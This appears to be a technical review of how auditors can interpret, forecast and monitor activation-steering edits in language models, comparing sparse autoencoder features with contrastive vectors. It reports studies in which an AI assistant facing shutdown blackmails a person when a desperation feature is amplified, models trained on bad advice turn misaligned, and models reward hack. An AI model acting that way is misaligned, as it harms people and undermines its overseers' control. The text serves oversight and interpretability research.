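An auditor can try to identify what a contrastive vector represents by running it through a sparse autoencoder's encoder and reading the labels of the active features. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* tests this on a corrigibility vector for the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, built from 340 pairs of prompts. As a control, the researchers also encoded a vector of all zeros, which represents no edit and should activate nothing. The results were almost the same. Four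 of the top five features were shared, and the highest activation was 95 for the corrigibility vector and 89 for the zeros.

The reason lies in the encoder's formula, σ(Wx + b). Activations share a large component m that is there whatever the text is about. If x = m + s, where s is specific to the text, then

Wx + b = Ws + (Wm + b)

Training sets the constants b so that they roughly cancel Wm. But a contrastive vector v is the difference between two averages, and the subtraction removes m. The encoder therefore computes Wv + b, with no Wm term for b to cancel. Because v is also much shorter than a typical activation, b largely determines which features appear. Making v longer doesn't solve this, because it doesn't restore m.

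The encoder also cannot assign negative activations, so it leaves out features that are more active on the negative prompts than on the positive ones. These made up 51.2% of the features active on either set of corrigibility prompts, though almost any two sets of texts would give about half. The encoder can also put misleading features in their place. One feature was active on the negative prompts and hardly at all on the positive ones, so the contrastive vector v pointed away from it. Another feature had a cosine similarity of −0.82 to the first, so v pointed towards it. This second feature appeared in the decomposition although it was rarely active on either set, and its label would have misled an auditor about the prompts.

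The paper's remedy is to encode the positive and negative examples separately and then subtract, as in sparse activation steering, but this introduces two reconstruction errors instead of one.

An auditor can also describe a contrastive vector without a dictionary, by finding the passages of ordinary text whose activations lie furthest along it. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) did this with linear classifiers in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* and found accidental patterns in labelled data about as well as they could with features. A language model could use such passages to label the vector, as it does for a feature.

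Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of Anthropic's Jacobian lens that may also help. The lens reads out the concepts a model represents at its middle layers. It is a single linear map at each layer, so applying it to v gives the same result as applying it to the two averages and subtracting. In principle it should avoid the problem with the missing component m, but they tested it on steps in a model's reasoning, not on steering vectors.

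A named feature is easier to describe than a contrastive vector mainly because someone has already labeled it. The label still helps an auditor who has a hundred edits to check.

### Forecasting the side effects of a vector

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* has the most thorough measurements of how contrastive vectors affect behaviours other than their targets. The researchers took 67 behaviours, such as concision, initiative and refusal, and built a difference-of-means vector for each behaviour in each of three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Between 47 and 52 vectors per model reliably moved their target behaviour. They steered with each of these vectors at several strengths, and a judge model scored every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours.

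Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of behaviours showed a statistically significant side effect. The median side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the usable range of strengths, while random directions moved scores by only about 0.007. About 64% of the variation followed a single pattern, from terse answers to elaborate ones. Anyone auditing a loyalty vector should therefore also check whether the chatbot explains more or less than before.

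Comparing the directions of two vectors is a common but poor way to predict side effects. A loyalty vector nearly at right angles to the refusal vector may still affect refusal. Raw cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of several refinements explained 23%. Similarity to the refusal direction had no positive correlation with the measured effect on refusal.

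Similarity measures can't fully predict side effects, because the similarity of A to B is the same as that of B to A, while side effects often differ by direction. Among pairs where steering towards either one significantly affected the other, the two effects had opposite signs in 18 to 26% of cases. In the smallest model, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Angles between value vectors are symmetric too, which weakens the case for using them to judge how specific the vectors are, as Mittal and colleagues partly did.

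The researchers' own forecast treats the two behaviours differently. From ordinary, unsteered text, they fit a matrix T that predicts what an activation at the edited layer will look like four or five layers later. They also fit a linear probe r for each behaviour at the later layer. The forecast effect of vector v on that behaviour is

forecast = (Tv) · r

Swapping the two behaviours changes both v and r, so the two forecasts can have opposite signs.

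This method got the direction right 68 to 78% of the time for the tenth of side effects it ranked as largest, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. It needed at most about 2,000 unsteered answers per model, whereas measuring the effects took about 128,000 steered ones. But the rank correlation between forecast and measured effects was only 0.35 to 0.39 for new vectors, while repeating the measurement on other prompts would give 0.83 to 0.91. Knowing which behaviours move easily under any steering was a better guide to the size of an effect.

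These forecasts are good enough to help an auditor decide which values to test first, but not to replace the tests. The 67 behaviours mostly concern style and conduct, so the method might do better or worse on values such as loyalty and conformity.

### Forecasting the side effects of a feature

*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* examines a similar question about features, using 300 from each of four models. It adds each feature's decoder direction to the residual stream and measures the stability and spread of the effect. Stability is how consistently the effect on the next token points the same way in different contexts. Spread is based on how many features in a later layer move noticeably.

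The forecasts used statistics that anyone can compute before steering, including how crowded the dictionary is around the feature's direction, which other features tend to be active with it, and which tokens it promotes directly. The rank correlation between the forecasts and the number of later features that moved was 0.56 in GPT-2, 0.61 in Pythia 70M, 0.38 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.63 in Llama 3.1 8B. For stability, it ranged from 0.40 to 0.59. Forecasts based on how often or how strongly a feature is active had correlations well below these.

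The more practical test was to pick features with clean forecasts and check whether their effects were clean. In Llama, these features had less spread, moving 0.209 later features per unit of effect on the output, compared with 0.281 for features with messy forecasts, but they were no more stable. In Pythia, they were more stable but had no clear advantage in spread. In GPT-2, they did better on both measures, and in Gemma, the two groups differed only very slightly in spread. The most useful statistic also changed from model to model, so an auditor would have to fit the forecast separately for each model and dictionary.

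The edits were tiny, however, with a multiplier of 1 in every model. If the decoder directions have a length of about 1, the activation norms given earlier, which come from slightly later layers, imply a relative strength of roughly 0.03 in Llama and 0.001 in Gemma. Edits that shift values are usually far larger, and in GPT-2 the advantage in spread had already faded at a multiplier of 2. Such a small edit may also partly explain Gemma's weak results.

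The correlations here can't be compared with those for contrastive vectors, although they look higher. One study forecast how a judge would score 67 behaviours in written answers, and the other forecast changes in activations and token scores after a much smaller edit.

### Whether the name improves the forecast

None of the statistics in the feature study came from labels, so to find out what a name adds, we need cases where someone chose features by their labels and then steered with them.

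The best evidence comes from work on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues trained four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). For each model, they listed the 200 features whose activity had risen most compared with training on good advice. They then read the labels and picked about 30 candidates per model, mostly about jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions), sarcasm, manipulation and role-play.

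The researchers added each candidate feature's decoder direction to a well-behaved model, and 20% of the candidates made it give misaligned answers. For comparison, they steered three of the models with 50 features drawn at random from the same lists of 200. For each feature, they took the highest share of misaligned answers it produced while the text stayed coherent. The table shows the average of these shares across features.

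| Model | Features chosen by label | Random features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63% | 0.06% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.22% | 0.06% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.28% | 0.20% |

A feature's label clearly gives some information about what steering it will do, though the researchers tried extra strengths on promising features, which may have widened the gap a little. But steering four out of five features with plausible labels didn't produce the expected effect. How much a feature's activity had risen during training didn't predict its effect either.

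The labels were also too vague to predict exactly what a successful feature would do. In response to the same question, one of the strongest Gemma 2 features made the model say it wanted everyone to worship it, and another made it prescribe rules for men and women. The features that best induced misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 also did not reliably remove it from misaligned models when subtracted.

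When several features have similar labels, the labels are nearly useless for choosing between them. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, collected ten groups of three to five features that looked alike, where suppressing only one of them changed the model's answer to a certain prompt. (The features came from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder.) They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to be the one that mattered, and scored the right one's position as

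(rank − 1) / (number of features − 1)

A perfect ranking scores 0, and guessing averages 0.5. Opus scored 0.457 when given only the passages that activate each feature. Adding the tokens that each feature promotes improved the score to 0.446, and adding the later features that each one tends to activate or suppress improved it to 0.355. The test had only ten cases, which were deliberately hard, and Anthropic presents the work as preliminary.

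One of their examples closely resembles steering towards a value. In a test scenario, an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and has the chance to blackmail the person responsible. Goel and colleagues found several features related to desperation, but only one made Claude Haiku 4.5 commit the blackmail when turned up. That feature was connected to later features about acting on desperation, while the others were connected to features about discussing it. Turning up a loyalty feature could likewise make a model talk about loyalty or give advice that favours it, and the feature's connections might reveal which. The same analysis should work for any direction in the residual stream, including a contrastive vector.

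A name therefore helps an auditor somewhat in listing candidates, but much less in forecasting what a particular edit will do. A fair test of whether names improve forecasts would use the same procedure for both kinds of direction. A decoder direction can replace v in (Tv) · r, so a researcher could forecast the side effects of labelled features and contrastive vectors in the same way, then check whether a person or model that also reads the labels makes better forecasts.

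### Monitoring each input

An auditor may also want to watch a value while the model is in use, whether or not anyone is steering it. For a feature, the natural reading is its activation level, z_f. For a contrastive vector, it is how far the activation lies along the vector:

reading = (h · v) / ‖v‖

A badly built vector gives ambiguous readings. For example, v = (2, 0, 2) mixes a value with formality. An informal message that expresses the value, at (2, 0, 0), and a formal letter unrelated to the value, at (0, 0, 2), both give a reading of 1.41. A clean feature for the value would give 2 for the message and 0 for the letter.

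Anthropic's persona vectors, published in 2025, use the contrastive approach. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method starts from a plain-language description of a character trait, automatically generates responses with and without the trait, and takes the difference between their mean activations. The resulting vector can be used to steer the model or monitor the trait, including changes in character from further training.

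OpenAI used features for a similar purpose in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o. They also trained copies of the model on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. One copy trained on bad car advice suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank.

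The researchers measured each feature's average activity on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misalignment, and compared the values before and after training. They steered with the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest was the "toxic persona" feature. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the copies that had been trained further.

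The toxic persona feature's activity separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones, and sometimes rose before the models' sampled answers showed any problem. Wang and colleagues propose using such features as an early warning. This is probably the most encouraging result for named features in auditing, because nobody had to decide beforehand to look for a toxic persona, whereas auditors can use a contrastive vector to monitor only a trait that someone has already thought of.

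The feature has limits as a monitor, though. The researchers found it by comparing some of the same models they later used it to distinguish, so it may work less well with other models and other kinds of training. They also judged each model as a whole by the feature's average activity over chosen prompts, which is easier than judging a single answer.

An auditor checking whether an update has changed a chatbot's values should look at features whose activity has fallen as well as those whose activity has risen. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the features whose activity had fallen most and found several that could realign a misaligned model when turned back up. Many of these did little to misalign the original model when turned down.

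### Where simple probes do better

If the auditor already knows what to watch for, the evidence favours simpler tools. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether features could detect harmful intent in users' requests to Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes on about 4,000 harmful and harmless requests, then tested them on other datasets with unfamiliar jailbreaks. They also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking for synonyms of words in a dangerous instruction.

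On unfamiliar data, an ordinary linear probe on the residual stream outperformed probes built on autoencoder features, ranking a harmful request above a harmless one about 99.9% of the time. The researchers had expected the features to do well there, because a probe limited to a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training set. The best single feature did much worse than the linear probe and couldn't fit even the training data. Combining about 20 features fitted the training data well but generalized less well to the new data. Further training of the autoencoder on chats closed only about half the gap.

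The features miss part of the information in the model's activations. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstructions instead of the original activations, its score on the unfamiliar data fell by 0.04 to 0.05. They offer several explanations for the rest, including that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts and that the dictionary may lack the right ones. Both concerns also apply to loyalty, which is hardly a simpler concept.

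Features did help the researchers find flaws in the data. In an early version, one of the best features for separating the two sets was a feature for question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers fixed this and similar flaws before training the probes, so some of the linear probe's success came from the features. But Kantamneni and colleagues got similar help from simpler methods, and they found that probes built on features rarely performed best across many datasets.

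These probes were trained classifiers, but contrastive vectors also detected concepts better than features did on AxBench. Recent monitors use probes as well. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports probes that detect in real time when a model is cheating to earn its reward.

Clamping can provide a useful log of the edit. If the company suppresses a deference feature only where it is active, it can record z_f on every token before the clamp and show the auditor which answers the edit touched and by how much, since the amount added is c − z_f. The recording must come before the clamp because any reading taken afterward would be c. Adding a constant vector changes every token equally, so a log of that edit would show no differences between tokens. The clamping log shows how much the edit changed an answer's activations, but not how it changed the advice.

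### How the laboratories rate these tools

After these and similar results, Smith and colleagues' team lowered the priority of its sparse autoencoder research but kept the method as one tool among several. The team thought the field had invested too much in sparse autoencoders. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described the team's broader shift from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks to solving practical problems and measuring the results.

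Anthropic's interpretability team has made the same shift. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to focus mainly on understanding models completely, by splitting them into interpretable components and working out how these interact. That has proved hard, and the team now favours work that can improve safety immediately or within about 18 months.

Monitoring activations directly is becoming more urgent because models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their outputs may reveal less than it used to. Activations can also help explain why a model misbehaved, which often depends on what it was representing at the time. The team has had more success with tools that translate internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses some of these in its monitoring, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough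 to be the main safeguard.

This judgment concerns research priorities and has little bearing on whether to clamp a loyalty feature. It suggests that laboratories now see more value in reading activations for a particular purpose than in building a complete dictionary of named features. The two can overlap, as when Anthropic's researchers studied the desperation features only months earlier to find the cause of a particular behaviour.

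### Reproducing the edit

Another team needs the original autoencoder to repeat a feature edit exactly, since a new training run may not produce a matching feature. Without that autoencoder, even an accurate label such as "loyalty to family" won't help them repeat the edit.

The team needs only the vector and its multiplier to repeat a contrastive edit exactly, and it can rebuild the vector from the examples. A more demanding test is to write several hundred new pairs to the same specification and check whether they produce a similar vector with similar effects. If they don't, the original vector probably depended on quirks of its examples. The nearest equivalent for a feature is to train a new autoencoder, which takes far more resources.

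Searches for features seem to be repeatable when the dictionary stays the same. Three of the four Llama features that Vetter and colleagues found, and one of their Qwen features, had already turned up in an earlier study that used the same autoencoders for these models but a different selection method. Results also agree across dictionaries, though more loosely. The strongest feature in Gemma 3 27B, which is active on attempts to bring out an "evil" assistant, resembles OpenAI's toxic persona feature in GPT-4o. Turning up the Gemma feature made 62% of the model's answers misaligned, more than any of the harmful training had. So the general finding holds across a change of model and autoencoder, even though the feature itself can't be transferred.

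### What to ask for

With either method, the auditor should ask for the exact model version, the layer, the formula for the edit and the tokens it applies to. The other details to record depend on the method.

| Entry | Clamped feature | Contrastive vector |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | The autoencoder file, the feature's number, and how many other features the company tried | All the examples, the prompts that produced them, and which tokens it averaged |
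| Contents | Passages that activate the feature weakly as well as strongly | Passages that lie furthest along the vector in each direction |
| Size of the edit | The clamp level, and the average and largest change as fractions of the usual activation norm | The vector's length, the multiplier, and their product as a fraction of the usual norm |
| Log during use | The feature's level on each token before the clamp | The reading along the vector before the edit |

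Passages that activate a feature weakly matter because its label usually comes from the passages that activate it most strongly, and Smith and colleagues note that low levels of activity often don't seem interpretable. The number of features tried also matters, because the more that were tried, the more the chosen one's results may be due to luck.

The record should also include results from tests on new questions that measure the target value in written advice, the model's other values, and its general ability. It should include results from the same tests with a random direction of equal size and with a plain instruction in the prompt. It should also list failures, including answers that never ended.

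Finally, the company should write down its forecast before it runs the tests. If it can't predict the results better than chance, it doesn't yet know what its edit does, however the feature is labeled. For a loyalty edit, it could state which way each of Schwartz's ten values will move. If all ten do move, random guessing would get at least nine right with probability 11 in 1,024, or about 1%. The true probability is somewhat higher, because related values tend to move together.
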